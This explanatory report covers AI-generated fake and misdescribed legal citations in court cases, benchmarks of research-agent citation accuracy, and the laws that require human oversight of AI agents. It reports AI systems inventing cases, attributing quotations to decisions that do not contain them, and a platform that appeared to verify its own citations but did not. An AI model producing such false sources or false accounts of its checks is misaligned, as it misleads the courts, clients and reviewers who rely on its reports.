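In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early US case from June 2023, a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to find cases they could cite against dismissal of an injury claim. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

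Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had defended the citations instead of correcting them. He also wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" a line other courts now quote.

England has no exact equivalent of the Rule 11 certificate for legal arguments, so its courts rely on lawyers' professional duties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, a barrister for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. In a second claim, which the High Court dealt with at the same time, a solicitor relied on the client's research. Of the 45 authorities in that claim, 18 did not exist, and many of the others did not support the points the solicitor cited them for.

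The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or use research that someone else did with AI, must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It warned that guidance alone would not be enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners would have to take practical steps.

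English duties on contrary sources go further than the Model Rules. A barrister must take reasonable steps to ensure that the court has all relevant decisions and legislation, whether or not they help the client. A barrister who read only the sources the agent cited would struggle to meet that duty.

### A real case cited for the wrong point

Judges have since had to deal with citations to real cases that do not support the claims made. In April 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion in *An v. Archblock* that contained such citations. The motion cited one decision for a point about discovery, but that decision concerned a motion to dismiss and did not address the point. The motion also attributed a quotation to another decision that did not contain it.

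*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), from the same court, shows that a correction can miss the problem. Opposing counsel pointed out invented quotations and legal propositions in a brief that the plaintiffs' lawyer had revised with an AI tool. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but the judge observed that it had only removed quotation marks and kept the false statements of law. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that company fiduciaries almost always share their company's financial interests. That decision is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

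Will held that lawyers cannot delegate their duties of candour and reasonable inquiry to a paralegal or a program. The lawyer in the case had also complained that the other side should have discussed the errors privately first. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

The court sanctioned the lawyer, who had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, on 13 November 2026, ordering a payment of $2,500. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and not verified the authorities personally. The court saw no point in ordering more training because the lawyer had already completed several AI ethics courses and led training inside the firm.

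Sanctions elsewhere have varied widely:

- A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.
- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in legal costs over false cases and holdings in three filings, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.
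- The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined in August 2026 to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed the errors quickly and taken full responsibility.

A lawyer's response once someone finds the error seems to matter a good deal. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the state's Supreme Court not to repeat the mistake, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Brinsa reports that the US Justice Department's ethics office found that a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing the use of AI, had knowingly breached the duty of candour.

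Supervisors can be at fault without using the AI tool themselves. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) criticised a senior lawyer who dismissed a new colleague over AI errors but could not explain why she herself had not read the cited cases. Her local co-counsel had also signed the document without reading the cases.

### What 2,334 cases measure

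Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It had 1,455 in mid-May. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

The database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal expressly found, or implied, that a party relied on material an AI system had made up. An opponent's accusation is not usually enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, and describes this as a personal judgement. The database covers invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases, but not every false citation or every use of AI.

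These criteria leave out errors that nobody noticed, errors that an opponent pointed out but the judge ignored, and errors that the lawyer corrected before a ruling. A misdescribed case is probably more likely to go unnoticed than an invented one, because someone who looks it up will find a real case. The database covers the US better than other countries, since US court records are easier to obtain. It gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

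The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not consider the total large. The decline is probably real for invented cases, which software can now catch easily. The figures are weaker evidence of a decline in misdescribed cases, and the latest ones may rise as courts publish more decisions.

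*State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December, shows why the criteria matter. The Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI for that section and could not explain the invented cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) criticises another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, for listing the case as an AI incident although the court never established where the citations came from. The court still referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

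In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a UK tracker that reached 100 cases in October, though some are only suspected. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

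### Orders to disclose AI use or check citations

Some judges have added their own requirements. After a party filed false citations in *An v. Archblock*, the court issued that party an *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, lists a March 2025 order from Delaware's Superior Court that required the parties to certify whether they used generative AI in future filings. Such orders may require parties to name the tool, identify the passages it wrote and confirm that someone checked them.

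Disclosure helps a judge identify which filings may need closer attention. But many search engines and word processors now include AI, so it is hard to say which uses count. A truthful disclosure also doesn't show whether anyone read the cases, and *State v. Smith* suggests that a denial of AI use is no more reassuring. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule for AI use in 2023 and dropped it the next year, while reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for their filings.

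An order to verify is more useful because it covers errors from any source. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's court rules now require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Read literally, that wording covers the first test and probably the second, but not whether a case is still good law or whether the lawyer left out contrary authority.

A bill introduced in New York on 16 November 2026 would hold judges to a similar standard. Brinsa explains that a judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly using fabricated authority, including materially false descriptions of real decisions. If the bill passes, judges who use a research agent will have a personal reason to read the sources it cites.

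### Source information in health-record software

US certification rules for health-record software have required some tools to show where they come from, but the government is about to cut those rules back. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification programme. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

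ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes the criterion as it stood before the change. That version requires software to support "source attributes", which are facts about a decision-support tool that users can look up. For tools built directly on published evidence, such as a drug interaction warning, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these attributes as a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release and revision dates.

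Predictive tools, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, have had a longer list of attributes since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31, including the tool's intended patients, training data, testing and known risks. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

Both requirements for predictive tools apply until 28 December 2026, when a rule known as HTI-5 removes them. The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the wider aim as reducing the burden on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will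 save $1.55 billion.

Most public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This answers ONC's first reason well, because a buyer needs the information once, before a tool goes live. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

The duty to give a citation for evidence-based tools may remain in force. In its summary of the proposed rule, ONC described the change as removing AI "model cards" from a criterion that would otherwise remain. The final rule removed only 14 of the program's 60 criteria, not the 34 proposed, so developers should check the final wording rather than the proposal.

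Even under the full rules, a physician could not have learned from the attributes whether the hospital's agent had evidence for a particular recommendation, because they describe the tool and stay the same for every patient. A fixed drug warning may rest on one guideline, which a hospital can check once, but a research agent selects new studies for each question. The hospital therefore needs the source passage behind each recommendation. A physician would need the same passage to review the recommendation's basis under FDA's criterion.

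### How accurately research agents cite

Measured citation accuracy depends on the test, the scoring method and the date of testing. The main 2025 studies tested systems that vendors have since replaced.

*DeepResearch Bench* by Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on general questions, using 100 research tasks in 22 fields. Software extracted each claim and its link from the agents' reports and retrieved the linked page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. About 78% of citations passed for OpenAI's agent, 81% for Google's and 90% for Perplexity's. Google's agent averaged about 111 supported citations per report and Perplexity's 31, which implies an average of roughly 25 failed citations per report for Google's agent and three or four for Perplexity's.

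Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) found lower citation accuracy, from 40% to 80%, in *DeepTRACE*, an audit that used 303 questions and included the deep research modes of several commercial products. The systems also tended to present one side of debatable questions, so this is one of the few studies relevant to the fourth test.

The 2026 study of reference hallucinations in commercial models and research agents applied the first test to more than 53,000 web addresses from ten systems. It found that between 3% and 13% of the addresses, depending on the system, had no record in a web archive and had probably never existed.

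Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions, producing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. An automated checker, which agreed with the consensus of doctors 88% of the time, judged whether each source supported the statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. That system was a chatbot with a search tool, so the result is only indirect evidence about research agents.

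The legal evidence is also indirect. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 questions. Its graders scored accuracy, the quality of the supporting authority, and whether the answer was suitable to use. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT did worse than the legal products on supporting authority. Hicks describes a newer test of AI-written briefs, run by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

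These results should replace the Stanford figure that lawyers often quote. According to UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. They counted wrong answers as well as false claims about what a source supports, so the figure is not a rate of invented cases. They published in 2025 but ran the tests in 2024, and the products have changed since.

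None of these tests covers an agent released in late 2026. A firm would learn more by checking a few hundred citations from its own agent, on the kinds of questions the firm asks, and checking again when the vendor changes the model.

### Whether a link beside every sentence is enough

Linking every sentence to its source would speed up review, but it would not by itself meet the legal duties. Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry, and a link does not show that the lawyer checked the source. Under the EU rule on investment recommendations, a link could identify a source clearly enough, but the firm would still have to judge whether the source is reliable. FINRA's rule on misleading omissions concerns facts the memo leaves out, which would have no links.

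A link to a source is also not enough to support some sentences. Suppose the broker-dealer's memo reads, "The company cut its debt by 12% and will meet its 2027 repayments," with a link to the annual report. The report supports the first half, but the second is the agent's forecast. A conclusion such as "the company can probably repay its debts" may rest on ten sources and some arithmetic. The reader needs to see how the agent reached that conclusion, and a link to only one of the sources would be misleading.

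A useful record for each important claim would contain the exact passage, from a saved copy if the page could change, and the date someone checked that the source was still current. It would also list any contrary source the agent found, with the reason for leaving it out, and name the person who read the passage.

A check that a tool only appears to perform can be worse than no check. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for State Farm's outside counsel who believed that an AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. It did neither, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. Before relying on a tool, a firm can test whether it catches such errors by giving it a draft with a few invented or misdescribed cases and seeing whether it flags them.

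### What a sampling check misses

A partner who has no time to read every authority may check a random sample. Suppose a filing cites 25 cases and two of them do not support the argument. If the partner reads five, the chance of missing both bad citations is (20 × 19) ÷ (25 × 24), or about 63%. The partner would have to read 19 of the 25 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad citations. If only one citation is bad, a sample of five misses it 80% of the time.

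Sampling works better for judging an agent than for approving a document. If a firm checks 300 randomly chosen citations from a month's work and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That may justify using the agent. But at a 1% error rate, a filing with 25 independent citations would still have a 22% chance of containing at least one error, and the lawyer's signature covers that filing.

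Errors may also come in groups. If a subagent misreads one table in an annual report, ten figures in the memo may be wrong while the rest are fine. A reviewer should therefore sample sources as well as sentences, and check every claim the conclusion depends on. For a court filing, that means reading every cited authority. For the broker-dealer's memo, it could mean checking every figure about debt and sampling the company history.

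Checking all 25 citations will not reveal a case that the agent left out. In the finance example, the reviewer could find evidence the agent retrieved but did not use by reading some of the 95 uncited pages, starting with those whose titles suggest bad news. To find evidence it never retrieved, someone has to search separately for sources that support the opposite conclusion, such as cases that enforce strict deadlines or reports that the company is in trouble.

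## What counts as human oversight

A person who checks a memo's citations oversees only the finished text. By then the agent has already sent its searches, opened its pages and decided what to leave out. Oversight can take place at four points, and different laws cover different ones. Suppose a bank's agent gathers facts on a loan applicant:

- Approval before an action: the agent asks a loan officer for permission before it searches a court register for the applicant's name.
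- Monitoring during the run: the officer can follow the searches and stop the agent if it starts reading about a namesake.
- Review of the finished report: the officer checks the report against the pages behind it.
- Final decision by a person: the officer, not the agent, grants or refuses the loan.

If the agent is about to include the applicant's illness in a web search, only approval or monitoring can prevent the leak. If it confuses the applicant with someone with the same name, the officer can still catch the mistake in the finished report. An officer who takes every final decision but never opens the sources may be passing on the agent's conclusion. None of the laws below requires all four forms of oversight.

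### Article 14 of the AI Act, item by item

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, so it will apply to the loan agent from December 2027 and probably to the hospital's agent from August 2028. The article requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

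Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The loan officer would need to know that the agent sometimes confuses people with the same name, and to see which pages failed to load.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The item mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which is what research agents do.
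- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the report labels an applicant "high risk", the officer needs to know what the label means and which findings led to it.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer has little real power to do this if the bank's lending software won't process an application without the agent's report.
- (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. For an agent with subagents, a safe halt would presumably mean stopping all of them, keeping the log and marking any partial report as incomplete.

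These items describe what a person must be able to do, without requiring anyone to approve the agent's searches or read every report. Article 14(5) does require approval, but only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Because the legislators wrote that requirement for one kind of system, it is hard to read a similar one into Article 14 for loan agents. A provider can still require approval through its instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

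Item (b) will be difficult to enforce. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, and nobody can easily establish whether an officer was "aware" of automation bias when approving a particular report. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. If a bank expects an officer to clear 50 applications in a morning, the provider can do little about it.

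The July 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Article 14. However, a new Article 2(13) allows limits on some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for high-risk products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027, so the oversight rules for the hospital's agent could still change. In the meantime, providers can consult a non-binding guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA.

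### The overseer's competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) concerns the people who do the overseeing. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support. The article does not define these words. For the loan officer, a reasonable reading would be:

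- Competence: the officer can judge evidence about a person's finances and recognise the agent's typical mistakes.
- Training: the officer has practised with this agent, and practises again when the provider changes the model.
- Authority: the officer can reject the agent's conclusion without asking a manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans.
- Support: the officer has enough time, access to the source pages and a specialist to ask.

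IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that deployers often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the officer overseeing the agent knew how it fails or could overrule it. Training records, a written statement of the officer's powers and caseload figures would be better evidence.

The duty in Article 26(2) is also stricter than the Act's general duty on AI literacy. The amended Article 4 requires a firm to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank that meets Article 4 by offering a course could still breach Article 26(2) if the officer who oversees its loan agent does not understand the agent.

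Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. So if officers keep finding other people's debts in the agent's reports, the deployer may need to do more than correct each report.

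### When a report is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

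Article 22 may affect a bank even if its officers sign every refusal. That risk grew in December 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

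The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would not have to give one.

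If an outside research company sells the bank reports that label applicants "high risk", and the bank refuses nearly everyone with that label, the company may be making the decision under Article 22 and would then need to rely on one of the exceptions. The company could argue that *SCHUFA* concerned a probability value, whereas it supplies written research. That argument is good if the reports contain only sourced facts, but weak if they end in a verdict, because excluding a written verdict from Article 22 would leave the same gap in protection as excluding a number.

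If the bank runs the agent itself, there is no second company to hold responsible, and the issue is whether the officer is really involved in the decision. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise firms to record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is. These guidelines are not binding, but the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

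### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package separate from the AI Act amendments. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments have since negotiated changes in the Council, and an April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposes keeping the prohibition and its exceptions.

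The governments kept a clarification of the contract exception. Under a recital in the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. At present, someone could argue that it is not. Under the same recital, a firm with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention.

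If this becomes law, a bank could more easily defend letting an agent decide ordinary loan applications alone. A person would then look at a refusal only if the applicant asked, so applicants who did not know their rights, or did not suspect a mistake, would get no human review under Article 22. Article 14 of the AI Act would still require the provider to ensure that people can oversee the agent.

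The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 23 November, Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* still called the package proposals. For now, the existing Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling apply. The May draft would not define how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside Article 22.

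### Supervision at a broker-dealer

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker-dealer to supervise its associated persons, broadly the people who work in its securities business. The firm needs a system and written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance, with a registered principal responsible for each type of business. An AI agent is not an associated person, so the rule applies to it indirectly, through the analyst who uses it and the business in which the firm uses it.

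In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), the law firm Snell & Wilmer reads FINRA's report as a warning that firms must apply the same controls to an agent's unauthorised intermediate steps as they would to a person doing comparable work. That may be prudent for an agent that can place trades, but FINRA itself only makes suggestions about agents.

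The memo's audience determines when a principal must review it. A memo that counts as a retail communication generally needs a principal's approval before it is sent. For correspondence, which reaches fewer retail investors, the firm can choose what to review based on risk, and can review it after it is sent. Memos for institutions need a review procedure, but not necessarily approval before use. Supervisors generally can't supervise their own work, so the analyst who ran the agent should not be the only reviewer.

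When someone reviews correspondence or an internal communication, Rule 3110 also requires the record to identify the reviewer, the communication, the date and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory issue. The rule's supplementary material adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", so a log showing only that a principal opened the analyst's email would not be enough. Rule 3120 requires firms to test their supervisory procedures, and a firm could use those tests to check whether its principals notice errors in memos that agents have drafted.

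### Supervision at a law firm

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.1 requires a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for nonlawyers who help with legal work. In 2012, the association changed "assistants" to "assistance" in that rule's title, which makes the rule easier to apply to outside services, though its text still refers to people.

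The association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 applies these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors should make sure that lawyers and staff are trained. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate might not need to read every contract in a larger set. But a lawyer cannot rely on the tool alone for a task that calls for professional judgement. The opinion is advisory, and states may take a different view.

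The food company's lawyer could therefore rely on a tested agent to sort 3,000 supply contracts by notice period, but could not file a brief after checking only a sample of the cases it cites. Neither the rules nor the opinion requires the lawyer to watch the agent work. The duty of confidentiality may still be a reason to do so, because reviewing the memo afterwards would be too late if the agent had already entered a client's secret into a search engine.

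### Decisions reserved for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers and health plans that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's AI agent may gather studies on a treatment but may not deny coverage for it. The statute does not require a licensed professional to make approvals, so an insurer can let software approve a request.

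A similar Arizona rule for insurers took effect in July 2026. Before a denial based on medical necessity, the insurer's medical director must review the case individually and use independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

These laws do not cover the hospital's agent, which suggests a treatment to the patient's own physician. A more relevant 2025 Texas statute, SB 1188, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they review the records the AI creates according to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. In Illinois, a 2025 law bars therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Other states also restrict the practice of medicine to licensed people, but licensing laws usually do not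 specify how closely a physician must check software. A hospital should look for newer rules in its own state, because legislatures are changing this area quickly.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the laws above, it deals with agents directly, but is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and choose checkpoints at which the agent must wait for a person's approval. High-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, are obvious places for these checkpoints.

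A research agent mostly reads, which rarely requires human approval. But a hospital could require approval before the agent sends patient details to an outside search service or opens a second patient's chart. A broker-dealer could require it before the agent emails a memo to clients.

The framework also addresses the risk that people will approve requests too readily. An officer who has to review each of an agent's 80 searches, for example, will probably soon approve them without reading. The framework recommends clear requests, training, automated monitoring and regular audits of whether the oversight works.

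The table compares the forms of oversight that each text calls for.

| Text | Approval before an action | Monitoring during the run | Review of the report | Final decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes; people must also be able to stop the system | Not of every report, but people must be able to interpret and reject it | Not expressly |
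| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Needed in practice to make the person's decision real | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 2210 | Before most retail communications go out | Not specified | Yes, with timing and depth that depend on the audience | No separate rule |
| Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, with Opinion 512 | No | No | Yes, to a degree that depends on the tool and task | Yes, where the task calls for professional judgement |
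| California SB 1120 | No | No | The clinician must consider the patient's own circumstances | Yes, to deny, delay or change care as not medically necessary |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Recommended at chosen checkpoints | Recommended | Depends on the checkpoints | Depends on the checkpoints |

### What an intervention log should contain

An intervention log records what people did with the agent's work and what they had seen. None of the texts in the table requires a complete intervention log for research agents, though some require parts of one.

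Suppose the agent's report says that a court ordered the loan applicant to pay a debt. The officer opens the judgment, sees that it concerns someone else and approves the loan. The table shows a useful entry, and its last column separates what a rule requires from what a firm would keep only as proof of oversight. The FINRA requirements would apply to a broker-dealer, not to this bank.

| Field | Example entry | Does a rule demand it? |
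|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Loan officer 14 | FINRA does, for reviews of correspondence and principals' approvals; otherwise inferred |
| Authority | May grant or refuse loans up to €50,000 | Inferred from Article 26(2) |
| Material seen | Second version of the report; the judgment; none of the other 29 pages | FINRA requires the firm to identify the communication; the supporting pages are inferred |
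| Time | Opened at 14:02, decided at 14:09 | FINRA requires the date; the times are inferred |
| Choice | Rejected the finding about the debt | FINRA requires a record of a principal's approval; a record of other choices is mostly inferred |
| Reason | Judgment names a person born in 1961; applicant born in 1988 | Inferred, though a US lender must keep its reasons for refusing consumer credit |
| Resulting change | Finding removed, loan approved | FINRA requires any action on a significant regulatory issue; otherwise inferred |

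The fields for authority and time matter most if someone later asks whether the officer could have prevented a mistake. Janssen argues that a log can establish this only if it shows that a person had both the authority to intervene and enough time to use it. Suppose the agent delivers its report at 14:00 and the bank's software automatically refuses the loan at 14:01. An officer who opens the report at 14:02 has the authority to intervene but is too late to prevent the refusal. The log should therefore record when the decision took effect and when the officer's authority began and ended.

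The firm should also log approvals that change nothing, because if it records only corrections, nobody can work out how often the officer accepts the agent's conclusion. But these entries don't prove that the officer reviewed the report carefully. A report may be open for seven minutes while the officer spends five of them on the telephone, and the reason the officer picks from a menu may not be the real one. The times are also personal data about the officer, so a bank in the EU needs a lawful basis for collecting them.

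### Oversight in name only

A reviewer who approves 200 reports in an eight-hour day without a break has 2.4 minutes for each, or about six seconds per citation if a report has 25. None of the laws above limits how many reports a reviewer may approve in a day. If each report only confirms an address, 2.4 minutes may be plenty. But an officer reviewing a loan report based on 30 pages could hardly consider all the relevant data in that time, and the bank would struggle to show that it had provided the "necessary support".

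A high approval rate can mean that the reviewer is not really checking or that the agent is very accurate. Better evidence is whether the reviewer opened the sources and rejected the reports that turned out to be wrong. In extreme cases, speed alone may show that the review was empty. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that an algorithm had marked for denial, though Cigna disputed the account. That pace would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of individual review. A broker-dealer's principal has more freedom with correspondence, and could read 20 well-chosen items properly instead of opening all 200.

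A reviewer who sees only a summary can miss errors even with enough time and attention. If the summary mentions "a court judgment for an unpaid debt", the officer cannot discover from the summary alone that the judgment names someone else. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable the officer to interpret the output correctly, which would usually mean giving access to the pages behind it. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's circumstances, so a summary that leaves out a relevant part of the patient's history is not enough. The lawyer who signs a filing has to read the cases. A summary with links to the passages can work for less important matters, but the intervention log should show which links the reviewer opened.

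Whether a reviewer must be able to stop the run depends on the law and the task. A high-risk agent that cannot be interrupted appears to fail Article 14(4)(e). Its provider could argue that a stop function is not "appropriate and proportionate" for a short run that only reads public pages, because the run can do no harm before someone reviews the report. That argument fails if the agent also searches with the applicant's personal details, because discarding the report does not undo those searches. Rule 3110 and the Model Rules do not mention a stop button, so a broker-dealer or law firm could rely on careful review afterwards if the agent handles no confidential information and cannot send anything to a client.

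A second agent that checks the first one's work does not count as human oversight under any of the laws above. Articles 14 and 26(2) refer to "natural persons", the GDPR to human intervention, and SB 1120 to licensed professionals. The principal under Rule 3110 and the lawyer under the Model Rules are also people. Firms may still use a checking agent, and may need one if they produce more reports than their staff can read. Suppose it examines 1,000 loan reports a day and sends 50 suspicious ones to an officer. The officer oversees those 50, but the other 950 get only an automated check, which may miss the same errors as the first agent if both use the same model. The officer should therefore also read a random sample of the 950, and have the authority to overrule the checking agent and to suspend both agents if the sample reveals serious errors.

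## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

Oversight rules assume that a competent person with enough time and information will notice an agent's errors and correct them. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI treat careful human review as sufficient protection. To judge whether it is, lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. Williams found that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail.

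Reviewers' catch rate is the share of errors they notice and correct. No trial appears to have measured it for a research agent's long, cited reports. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on doctors, law students and bank staff, whose tasks differed in important ways from reviewing such reports.

### Automation bias and other reasons for missing an error

Suppose an agent's report attributes someone else's court debt to a loan applicant. A loan officer who has the time, skill and documents to check the finding, but accepts it because the agent produced it, shows automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output. An officer might also accept the error for reasons other than automation bias, such as having no time to open the court judgment, lacking the skill to interpret it, or seeing only a summary.

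A lighter caseload helps an officer who lacks the time to open the judgment, but not one who sees no reason to open it.

In practice, the causes of over-reliance on automation overlap. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military that attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. A rushed reviewer has less attention to divide. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check. This suggests that reviewers would defer more to a report with 25 citations, because each one has to be checked.

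### Doctors who received faulty advice

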